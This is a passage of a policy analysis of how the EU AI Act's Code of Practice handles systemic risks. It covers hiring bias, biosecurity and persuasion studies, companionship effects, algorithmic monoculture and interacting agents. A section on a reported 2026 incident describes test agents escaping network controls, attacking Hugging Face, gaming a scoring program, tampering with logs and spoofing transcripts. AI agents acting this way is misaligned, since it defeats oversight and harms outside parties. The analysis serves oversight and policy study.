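The drafters' remaining defence is that other laws cover these risks. This has held up fairly well for some risks. The Digital Omnibus, for example, has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material, which was one of the civil society groups' concerns. The defence works less well for the recruitment tools. The Act's high-risk rules cover them, but lawmakers postponed those rules to December 2027 after the drafters had made their argument. Until then, applicants have to rely mainly on data protection and ordinary anti-discrimination law.

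A more lasting problem, according to CDT, is that the provider of a high-risk system has to manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through its system's design or by providing technical information. If the bias comes from the model, the software firm may be unable to do much about it, and may not even know how the developer trained the model. CDT's other examples are the Digital Services Act, which requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from very large online platforms and search engines, and the Digital Markets Act, which doesn't require them at all.

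The overlap argument would also remove some of the four listed risks, because hacking and making nerve agents are already crimes. They are listed anyway because criminal law deals with the attacker and doesn't make anyone test the model in advance. Much the same is true of employment law, which deals with the employer.

On balance, the four risks belong on the list, but the reasons for leaving discrimination off it are weak, except for the narrow reading of "specific". If that reading is correct, the drafters had little choice, since they couldn't extend the Act. Otherwise, the Code lets each provider decide whether to assess a risk that the Act requires all of them to assess.

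### What happens in practice?

Suppose the developer of the model behind the recruitment tools reaches "non-discrimination" on its list. It has two options.

A provider can identify discrimination as a systemic risk. If it does, it must put that risk through the full assessment, and it can't release the model without further safeguards if the risk is unacceptable.

Or the provider can conclude that the risk of discrimination isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. The Code requires it to describe its identification process in the Model Report, so it can't ignore the subject. But the description could be short, and no further work on the risk would follow. External evaluators would be unlikely to correct the decision, because the Code only requires them for risks the provider has identified. The remaining check is the AI Office, which receives the report and can question the reasoning.

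A careful provider has a strong financial reason to choose the second option. CDT complained that the March 2025 draft discouraged providers from assessing these risks, and the final Code hasn't entirely removed that disincentive. A provider might still assess discrimination risks because it expects the AI Office to ask about them, or because a scandal would cost more than the tests.

The published evidence about what companies do is limited and somewhat old. The authors of *Civil society’s urgent warning* looked at the safety frameworks that the chairs had cited as models for the third draft. These came from nine companies:

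| Company | Version of the framework | Beyond the four? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | Leaves out bias and discrimination |
| Meta (not a signatory) | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Leaves out bias and discrimination |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, xAI | Versions up to early 2025 | At most one sets out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material meaningfully |

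The groups found only one exception among all nine and didn't name it. Mistral, the main European signatory among the large developers, wasn't on the chairs' list. The groups were campaigning to change the draft, and "meaningfully" leaves room for judgement, but readers can fairly easily check that the Google and Meta documents omit bias.

All of these versions are older than the final Code, and companies revise such documents often. They show where the companies started, before anyone had a duty to search for other risks, but they can't show whether signatories now comply. Checking that would require the part of each Model Report that describes the search, which the AI Office receives but the public may never see.

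A company may also test for bias without mentioning it in its safety framework. Anthropic, for example, has published research on bias in its models. But a risk in the framework has acceptance criteria, and failing them stops the release. If a bias test outside the framework produces a worrying result, the Code still allows the company to release the model.

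## What can testing a model show about harm to society?

A provider's test results describe its model, but several other things determine whether that model harms anyone. A regulator would need to know:

- capability: what the model can do;
- tendency: how likely it is to do it;
- use: who uses the model, how often and for what;
- safeguards: what could stop a bad output from doing damage, such as a filter or a person who checks it;
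- harm: what happens to people as a result.

In an invented example with the same recruitment tools, tests show that 1 in 100 older applicants would wrongly be denied an interview because of the model's bias. If a million older people apply through these tools each year and recruiters catch half of the mistakes, 5,000 people lose an interview they should have had. If only 10,000 apply, the same test result means 50 lost interviews.

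Each of the usual methods covers only part of this chain:

| Method | What it can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scored answers) | Capability | Whether ordinary users get the same help from the model, and what they do with it |
| Adversarial testing | Tendency to misbehave; how well safeguards resist attack | How many people will attack them, and with what result |
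| Controlled trials with people | The model's effect on what users achieve, think or feel | How many people will use it; effects on other kinds of people, or after the trial ends |
| Usage monitoring | Who uses the model and for what; warning signs in conversations | What happens outside the conversation; whether the model caused it |

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap": tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The report also notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a test may miss a dangerous capability.

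Usage monitoring can estimate how many real users show signs of a problem, which no benchmark can do. OpenAI's data, which Bengio and colleagues cite, suggest that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with psychosis or mania. But the data don't show whether ChatGPT made these people worse, helped them or made no difference, and OpenAI could only collect the data after release.

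### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Language models do very well on biology benchmarks, which is one reason people worry that they could help a beginner make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether beginners get more done in a laboratory with a model's help.

The participants were 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks. Of the participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety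 classifiers off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

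The main result is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The combined estimate is more informative, suggesting a modest benefit for this kind of person and making a very large one unlikely.

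It is hard to estimate the risk to a population from the trial's results. The trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. It also provides little evidence about people with some training, who may benefit more than novices because they ask better questions, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. The models tested are now more than a year old.

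A trial of this size is also too small to measure rare successes reliably, and for a biological attack, one success among a great many people is enough to matter. Suppose a beginner's chance of success is 1 in 1,000 without AI and 2 in 1,000 with it. The trial would then record no successes in either group about four times out of five, even though AI had doubled the risk. Only a trial with many thousands of participants could reliably find the difference, and nobody is likely to run one.

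Results also depend on which step toward harm is measured. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* presents the trial alongside a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. The two results aren't directly comparable because the tasks, and probably the models, differed. But a provider that relied only on the computer-based tasks could easily overestimate what a novice would achieve in the laboratory.

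Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet, which may also be the wrong comparison under the Act. If a risk is legally systemic only when the most advanced models make it significantly larger, those models need to be compared with older or weaker ones, which the trial wasn't designed to do.

### Nearly 19,000 attempts at persuasion

The evidence that models have the capability is much stronger for harmful manipulation, another of the Code's specified risks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

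AI moved opinions further than every group of people it competed with. Its lead was 8.2 points over members of the public, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 4.6 over debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results.

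In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave about 21p more than the control group, while those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7p more than the control group.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the same model can outperform the experts or only match them, depending on how the product delivers its answers.

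In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered about the policies 5 to 10 months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

These figures support a fairly firm conclusion about the average person who has one such conversation. The effect on an electorate also depends on how many people have one. If a campaign gets 2% of voters to have one conversation each, and the effects are the same as in the experiments, average opinion across all voters shifts by about 0.26 points at first, and the shift is 0.04 points after several months. If half of all voters have one conversation with the same model, the shifts are about 6.5 points and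 1 point.

Real campaigns could differ from this in either direction. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, which the experiments didn't test, and opposing campaigns might cancel each other out. The participants were also paid, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. People who aren't paid may be unwilling to talk for that long. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people digital content reaches varies far more than how persuasive it is.

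Not all of this persuasion is manipulation. The Code's definition requires a distortion of behaviour or beliefs, and a person who changes their mind because of good evidence hasn't been manipulated. In a separate experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of the chatbot's claims passed an accuracy check, so its persuasion didn't depend mainly on falsehoods. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect, and a company can add such a notice without changing the model.

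On the other hand, participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied. A high persuasiveness score could therefore mean that a model informs people well or that it misleads them effectively, and a provider would have to check the model's claims to find out which.

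### Harm that takes weeks to appear

A single conversation with a friendly chatbot may contain nothing that a tester would object to, but harm could still emerge after a hundred of them.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of a language model, whose replies ranged from cold and formal to very warm and aimed at building a relationship. They controlled the "dose" of warmth by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. They then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to the different versions for a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

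At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the lead had fallen to 4 points. Yet users of the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and had a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. After only one conversation, the difference in that wish a month later was too small to detect, so a test based on a single session would have shown that the warmer versions were appealing but missed the attachment.

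Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warmer version of the AI instead of a colder one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. They call this pattern a signal of dependency, which is not a diagnosis. If the same rate applied to ten million users, it would affect about 430,000 people. However, the warmer versions had no detectable effect, good or bad, on emotional or social health. The trial is therefore good evidence that attachment grew without a benefit, but much weaker evidence of harm.

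Effects on wellbeing may take longer than a month to appear. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up more intensive or personal use tended to report lower wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for much of the link between use and wellbeing.

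This is longer than the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but the evidence is weaker. Nobody assigned people to use the app, so those who were already seeing less of their friends may have used it more. The survey measured time with other people only at the end, 63% of the original participants had dropped out, and the estimated effects were very small. Still, Zhang and colleagues are surely right that one can't judge this risk from individual exchanges. They add that a user's friends and family may lose company too, even if they have never used the app.

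A provider looking for such effects before release could just about fit a four-week trial into the 20 business days that the Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. A year-long study would take too long, and the provider would probably have replaced the model by the time it ended.

A quicker option is to test models for the trait that causes attachment. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models for relationship-seeking behaviour, using 100 prompts, and found that scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. A provider could run a test like this in an afternoon, but it would need the human trial to interpret the score. In that trial, attachment was strongest for moderately warm versions and weaker for the warmest one, so a provider that made its warmest model slightly cooler could increase attachment.

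The model in the trial, Llama-3.1-70B, is also not particularly advanced. It probably falls below the compute threshold, so its provider might not have had to assess this risk.

### Jobs and independent judgement

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean risks that result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the AI Act uses the term differently. Their two examples are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them. They class weapons, hacking and manipulation as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. So none of the Code's four specified risks is systemic in their sense, even though Yoshua Bengio worked on both documents.

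Both of their examples are diffuse harms. The evidence on jobs, which runs to late 2025, is mixed. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that employment had fallen among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but had held steady or grown among older workers in the same occupations.

Testing a model could help identify which jobs it may affect. A provider could take the tasks that make up a job, measure how many the model does as well as a worker and at what cost, and repeat this for each new model. But Bengio and colleagues caution that such benchmarks may not reliably predict effects on employment or wages. Even the direction of these effects can be unclear. They cite research in which automating the expert parts of a job tends to lower wages but open the job to more people, while automating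 the simple parts tends to raise wages but reduce the number of jobs. The outcome also depends on whether customers buy more when the work gets cheaper. No test of the model would measure these effects, though a statistical office could measure many of them.

Job losses might fit the Act's definition of systemic risk better than biased hiring does. They affect the Union market, and they would probably grow with the models' capabilities. The closest example in the Code of Practice is a threat to economic security, but it doesn't mention employment.

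Testing a model for its effect on autonomy is harder still. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of clinicians who had used AI to help them detect tumours. After three months, their ability to detect tumours without it was about 6% lower. Such a loss can happen even if the AI makes no mistakes. A more accurate tool may even give people more reason to stop practising, so a better test result could go with a larger loss of skill.

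Testers can check a model's answers for some relevant tendencies, such as whether it flatters users, agrees with their mistakes or admits doubt. But to measure the loss of skill, researchers have to take the tool away from people who have used it for a while and see how they manage. Bengio and colleagues say that methods for detecting the combined effect of many such losses on society are lacking, and that the possibility of such an effect remains highly speculative.

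### When is it enough to test the model?

Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that it is a mistake to look for safety in a model. He draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with accidents in software-based systems for decades. In this discipline, safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them. A reliable component can still be part of an unsafe system, so working on models alone can't make AI safe.

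This is a convincing description of how harm comes about, and the trials above support it. Testing models can still be useful, because a regulator doesn't have to understand everything that leads to a harm if it can remove one thing the harm depends on, and a model's capability is often the easiest to remove.

A provider can test a model before anyone uses it. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the help may have been modest at the time. But an unnecessary safeguard does far less harm than an epidemic, so adding the safeguards was better than waiting for evidence of actual harm.

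The provider also has more control than anyone who builds on the model or uses it. It can retrain the model, restrict access or decide not to release it. An employer with a biased hiring tool can stop using it, but that doesn't help applicants at other employers that use it. If the provider lets people download the model, it loses most of this control on the day of release, because it can't recall the copies.

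The best argument for testing is that some severe harms can't happen through a model that lacks the necessary capability. If a model is no help at all in finding software flaws, it won't help criminals find them, and nobody needs to estimate how many criminals there are. A negative result can therefore rule out such harms, provided that the testers brought out everything the model can do and nobody adds to its abilities later. After a positive result, the regulator still needs to examine the other steps between capability and harm to know how large the risk is.

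This defence works well for weapons and sophisticated hacking, where lack of skill is one of the main things stopping people. It works only partly for persuasion, because models can already persuade people, and the size of the risk now depends mostly on who uses them and how many people those users reach. It hardly works for companionship, because even a fairly ordinary model can seem warm enough for people to become attached to it.

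Model tests can still detect some diffuse harms. Biased hiring is diffuse, but each small part of it appears in the model's output. By a standard calculation, detecting a gap of one percentage point between two groups of applicants, say 50% and 49% recommended for interview, takes about 39,000 CVs per group. A trial with that many people would be enormously expensive, but a model can score the CVs overnight. Using the same CVs for both groups, with only the age changed, would normally reduce the number needed.

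Testing is much less useful when the harm develops in people, as with attachment or the clinicians' loss of skill, or in a market, as with jobs. More prompts won't help, because the model's answers may have nothing wrong with them. The provider would need months-long trials and data from employers, hospitals and statistical offices, but it doesn't have most of this data and can't demand it.

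## Are risks from many interacting AI systems covered?

Model evaluations examine one model at a time, but some harms depend on how many AI systems there are and how they relate to each other. This can happen in three ways:

- Many companies rely on the same model, so they all inherit its mistakes.
- Companies use different models, but the models make the same mistakes.
- AI systems act on one another, with a result that none of them would have produced alone.

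Hacker and colleagues use the term "multi-model systemic risks" for both shared mistakes and interaction between systems. Separating the two is useful because shared mistakes don't require any contact between the systems. For example, two models that have never exchanged a message can still wrongly reject the same applicant.

### Three employers with the same error rate

Suppose that the same 10,000 qualified people apply to three employers, and that each employer's hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of them. What happens to the applicants depends on how far the mistakes overlap:

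| Employers that wrongly reject the applicant | Independent mistakes | Different models, half of the mistakes in common | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,290 | 8,078 | 9,000 |
| One | 2,430 | 1,346 | 0 |
| Two | 270 | 75 | 0 |
| All three | 10 | 501 | 1,000 |

If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three employers reject a qualified applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the employers share one model that makes the same mistakes everywhere, the chance is 10%. In the middle column, half of each model's mistakes fall on the same 500 people and the rest fall at random, so all three employers reject about 5% of applicants.

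Each tool makes 1,000 mistakes in each of the three columns. A provider that tests its model on these applicants will therefore find a 10% error rate in every case, even if the other two employers switch to the same model. With ten employers instead of three, the chance that all of them reject an applicant is one in ten billion if the mistakes are independent, but still 10% if the employers share a model.

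### One vendor and 156 employers

Researchers call this situation "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that all grow the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for its effects in four years of records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants using online games. The data cover about 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications and 156 employers.

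The company trained models for each client, using the results of at least 50 current employees as examples of success. On average, the models didn't recommend 41.8% of applications, and recruiters were unlikely to consider those further.

Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% didn't get a recommendation for any of them. Of those who applied for ten, 4% got none. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough, because some positions are more selective than others. Bommasani and colleagues used a baseline that accounts for this and still found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

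The software probably doesn't cause all of the excess. Weak candidates tend to fail everywhere, and people who keep failing have more reason to apply for a tenth position. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently. But the researchers had designed the invented CVs to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every employer to turn down. The comparison may therefore overstate the effect of a shared vendor.

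A simulation avoids the problem of who chooses to apply again. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 of its models on 939 randomly chosen applicants. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, but applicants don't apply everywhere. If they applied only for positions connected to the ones they had actually sought, they would need 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected every time to below 0.1%. If the decisions were independent, ten would be enough.

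Different companies also shared 42 of the models, so an applicant to two companies that shared a model could get the same score twice. Very few people in the data had applied to two such companies.

Some positions also had larger racial disparities than the overall average. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9. US regulators usually look more closely only when the ratio is below 0.8. But about 11% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Similarly, a provider that reported one average bias score for a general-purpose model could miss differences between products.

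The pymetrics models are small programs trained on game results, and the data end in 2022. The data are good evidence that a shared vendor and repeated rejection can occur together in real hiring, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens with language models.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Employers could try to avoid the problem by buying tools built on different language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this would help, using over 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

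In one study, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions. Random guessing among the wrong answers would produce a match only a third of the time. On another set, which mostly had ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, had more of their mistakes in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The researchers suggest that models' errors may be becoming more alike as the models improve. The models they tested date from around 2024 or earlier, so the finding needs to be checked on current ones.

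They also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was around 0.65, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell together perfectly. This probably overstates the problem, because an "error" here is the difference between the model's rating and a human's. If the human misjudged a CV, all the models would appear to make the same mistake.

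A similar difficulty affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no false beliefs. The high correlations do show that averaging the three models' forecasts would remove little of the error, which matters to anyone who treats agreement between models as confirmation.

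Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers had chosen independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. All the employers had the same job description, and some applicants were probably poor matches for it, so not all of the 20% were rejected by mistake. Still, using different models protected applicants much less than independent decisions would have.

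*Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds that correlated biases in language models can make people in some groups more likely than others to be rejected everywhere. A modest bias in one model only slightly disadvantages someone who can apply elsewhere, but the disadvantage is more serious if every other tool has the same bias.

### Is a shared model worse for applicants?

If every employer rejects the same people, the employers still have the same number of jobs to fill, so other people get them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) therefore looks at which candidates ultimately get jobs, as well as which ones a given algorithm rejects.

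Kim and colleagues also simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 employers that could each hire one person. When all the employers used the same model, the applicants who got jobs ended up with employers they liked better, because they tended to receive several offers and could choose among them. Sending many applications also mattered less, which helps people who have little time to apply. Someone who applied to 30 employers was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

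Employers may lose from sharing a model, though. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed mathematically that monoculture can be harmful even when no unexpected shock makes the shared algorithm fail. One reason is that a second employer with its own method may notice a good applicant whom the first employer missed. Among the markets that relied on language models in simulations by Kim and colleagues, the best applicants had the lowest chance of a job where every employer used the same model. Employers got the best results from using the latest models from several companies, even though those models' errors were correlated, because accuracy mattered more than variety.

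These advantages are real, but they are averages and don't help people whom every employer rejects. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* recounts the case of Kyle Behm, whose job applications failed repeatedly. He learnt that the companies all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that such exclusion can be unfair even if the algorithm is very accurate overall. For a law meant to protect fundamental rights, it surely matters whether 3,000 mistakes affect 3,000 people or the same 1,000 people repeatedly.

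### When AI systems act on one another

In all the cases so far, each system would have made the same decision if the others hadn't existed. When systems interact, what one does changes what the others do next. Such interaction matters more as companies give AI agents access to tools, money and each other.

In an invented example with ten trading agents, agent 1 sells as soon as some bad news arrives. Agent 2 sells only after the price has fallen by 1%, agent 3 after 2%, and so on up to agent 10 after 9%. Each sale lowers the price by another 1%. Agent 1's sale therefore triggers agent 2's, which triggers agent 3's, until all ten have sold and the price is 10% lower.

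If agent 4 waits for a fall of 5% instead of 3%, the selling stops after three sales and the price falls by only 3%. No agent moves the price by more than 1% on its own, so tests of individual agents would find little to worry about in either case. A tester would need to run all ten in the same simulated market to see the difference.

AI agents could also collude. The pricing agents of two rival shops could each learn that a price cut leads the other to cut its prices too. Both might then keep prices high without exchanging a message. Each agent would be doing its job of making money for its shop, but customers would pay more.

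Interaction can also improve results. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine in its offices. The machine lost money at first. The business did much better in a second trial, which had better models, better oversight tools and another agent acting as chief executive, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement was due to the second agent. When the same setup ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

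### The attack on Hugging Face

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models.

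*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents worked together. Two of the investigators came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

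Their aim seems to have been fairly mundane, as the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days working together to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

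It is hard to tell how much of the damage came from interaction between the agents. OpenAI attributes the incident primarily to one highly capable research model, and a single copy of that model might have done some of the damage alone. But the agents ran in separate test environments, and the message board let them pool their findings and divide up the work. An evaluation of one agent without access to the board wouldn't have reproduced this cooperation.

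The investigation also had limits. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to consider only events between 7 and 13 July. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Anyone monitoring agents by reading each one's own record could therefore be misled about what the group is doing.

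All of these agents belonged to OpenAI, which controlled the models, the test environments and the records, so it could in principle see every message and shut everything down. If 1,200 agents from ten companies had met on a public website, each company would have seen only its own part of the conversation.

### Interaction in the Code of Practice

The drafters of the Code did think of interaction. Appendix 1.3, the list of possible sources of systemic risk by Samwald and colleagues, includes:

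- a tendency towards "colluding" with other AI models or systems;
- poor coordination or conflict with them;
- access to tools, among them other AI models and systems;
- interactions with other AI models or systems in general.

The glossary defines a source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk "alone or in combination with other factors". A provider therefore can't dismiss a risk just because it also depends on a competitor's model. If the trading agents could together cause a market crash, the provider of the model behind agent 4 would have to consider how that model might contribute.

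The Code covers interaction among a provider's own models quite well. In risk assessment, "a model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk. A provider can also write one Model Report for several models if it can't explain the assessment of one without the others. An attack like the one on Hugging Face falls under cyber offence and probably loss of control, two of the specified systemic risks. The Code's security measures also include isolating models so that they can't escape. However, OpenAI describes the main model as internal-only, while the Act's duties concern models that a provider places on the EU market.

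Shared mistakes get much less attention. The list of sources includes discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and the number of users, which together cover the case of many employers relying on one flawed model. It doesn't mention different models making the same mistakes, and the final text omits the second draft's example of "single points of failures".

Correlated mistakes might still satisfy the Act's hardest condition, that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. On the risk-level reading, this condition requires the most advanced models to make the risk significantly larger. Suppose that better models reduce the error rate in the three-employer example from 10% to 6%, but the proportion of mistakes they have in common rises from half to nine tenths. The proportion of qualified applicants rejected by all three employers then rises from 5.0% to 5.4%, even though each model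 is more accurate. With a smaller increase in overlap, that proportion would fall. Whether the condition is met could therefore depend on how much the models' mistakes overlap, which no provider can calculate from its own model alone.

### What can one provider do?

When many companies rely on the same model, its provider can correct a mistake for all of them at once. The provider could also make the companies' decisions overlap less without making the model more accurate, for example by advising them to decide borderline cases at random so that the same person doesn't narrowly fail everywhere.

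To address mistakes that different models share, a provider would first have to find out what the other models get wrong. This is fairly easy. The provider can use answers that public leaderboards have already collected, as Kim and colleagues did, and it can buy access to most competitors' models. The Code also suggests market analyses of other models as a source of information. But it is unclear what the provider should do with the result. It can make its model more accurate, which is worth doing anyway. Customers would not pay for a model to be deliberately different from its competitors, and the difference could make it worse.

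Interaction is harder to test. A provider can put its agents in a simulated market with those of other companies, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty models can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even without counting the different instructions and tools that customers give them. Any of these models may also change the following month.

The Code's examples of safeguards include techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as identification for models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. These are optional, and most depend on other companies, because identification is only useful if other agents check it and a protocol only works if other agents use it too.

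Incident reports have a similar weakness. The provider has to describe the chain of events and analyse how its model's outputs contributed. If agents from two companies cause a serious incident together, each provider may be able to explain only its own model's part. In the hiring example, there might be no incident to report, since an applicant rejected by three employers cannot know that the tools made the same mistake.

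### Why does nobody have to assess the combined effect?

The Code's duties cover the systemic risks "stemming from the model". A provider must also decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, but in context this means the total risk from its own model. No measure requires providers to combine their results.

Suppose ten providers each estimate that their model creates a 0.5% chance per year of serious disruption to a financial market, and each considers anything below 1% acceptable. All ten can release their models. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disruption in a year is about 4.9%, which none of the providers would have accepted from a single model. The models could also create further risk by reacting to one another, and that risk might not appear in any provider's estimate.

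The more natural reading of Article 55 is that each provider must deal with the systemic risks from its own models, not the combined effect of all providers' models. The article refers to systemic risks at Union level from the use of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the plural could suggest a wider duty, but it also addresses "providers" in the plural. It would also be strange to make a company responsible for competitors' models that it can't inspect or change.

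Gardhouse and colleagues see this as a general weakness of rules built around separate models and systems. They argue that the Act assumes one can draw a boundary around an AI system when it goes into use, that its risks will stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be divided among clear roles. Such rules will probably miss risks that arise when agents operate in the real world. Their argument is persuasive for agents from several companies, but less so for the Hugging Face attack, where one company had both the duty and the means to prevent it.

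Cooperation between providers could fill part of the gap. The Code's recitals mention agreements to exchange information about risks and encourage providers to share evaluation methods. But these companies compete and have good commercial reasons to keep their customers and plans secret.

### Could regulators do it instead?

The best reply to this criticism is that a public authority should make the combined assessment. The AI Office can investigate systemic risks at Union level, and it receives Model Reports from all the signatories, so it can see things that no single provider can. If agents from two companies cause an incident, the AI Office should receive reports from both.

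Some sector regulators already watch for shared dependencies. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law for the financial sector, requires banks and insurers to consider how heavily they depend on individual technology suppliers. It also lets European supervisors oversee suppliers they designate as critical to the sector. The European Systemic Risk Board monitors the financial system as a whole. If most European banks used the same model to approve loans, or their trading agents began to react to each other, financial authorities would at least be responsible for noticing.

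This reply is convincing for finance, where supervisors have worked for decades on the problem of banks failing together. It is weaker for hiring, which has no equivalent of a central bank. Even where the law requires audits of hiring algorithms, as in New York City, Kim and colleagues found little analysis of several employers sharing an algorithm or of correlations between models. Bommasani and colleagues could study the question only because one vendor agreed to share its data.

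The AI Office couldn't use the Model Reports alone to measure how far models' mistakes overlap. Providers choose their own tests, and results from different tests can't show whether two models reject the same person.

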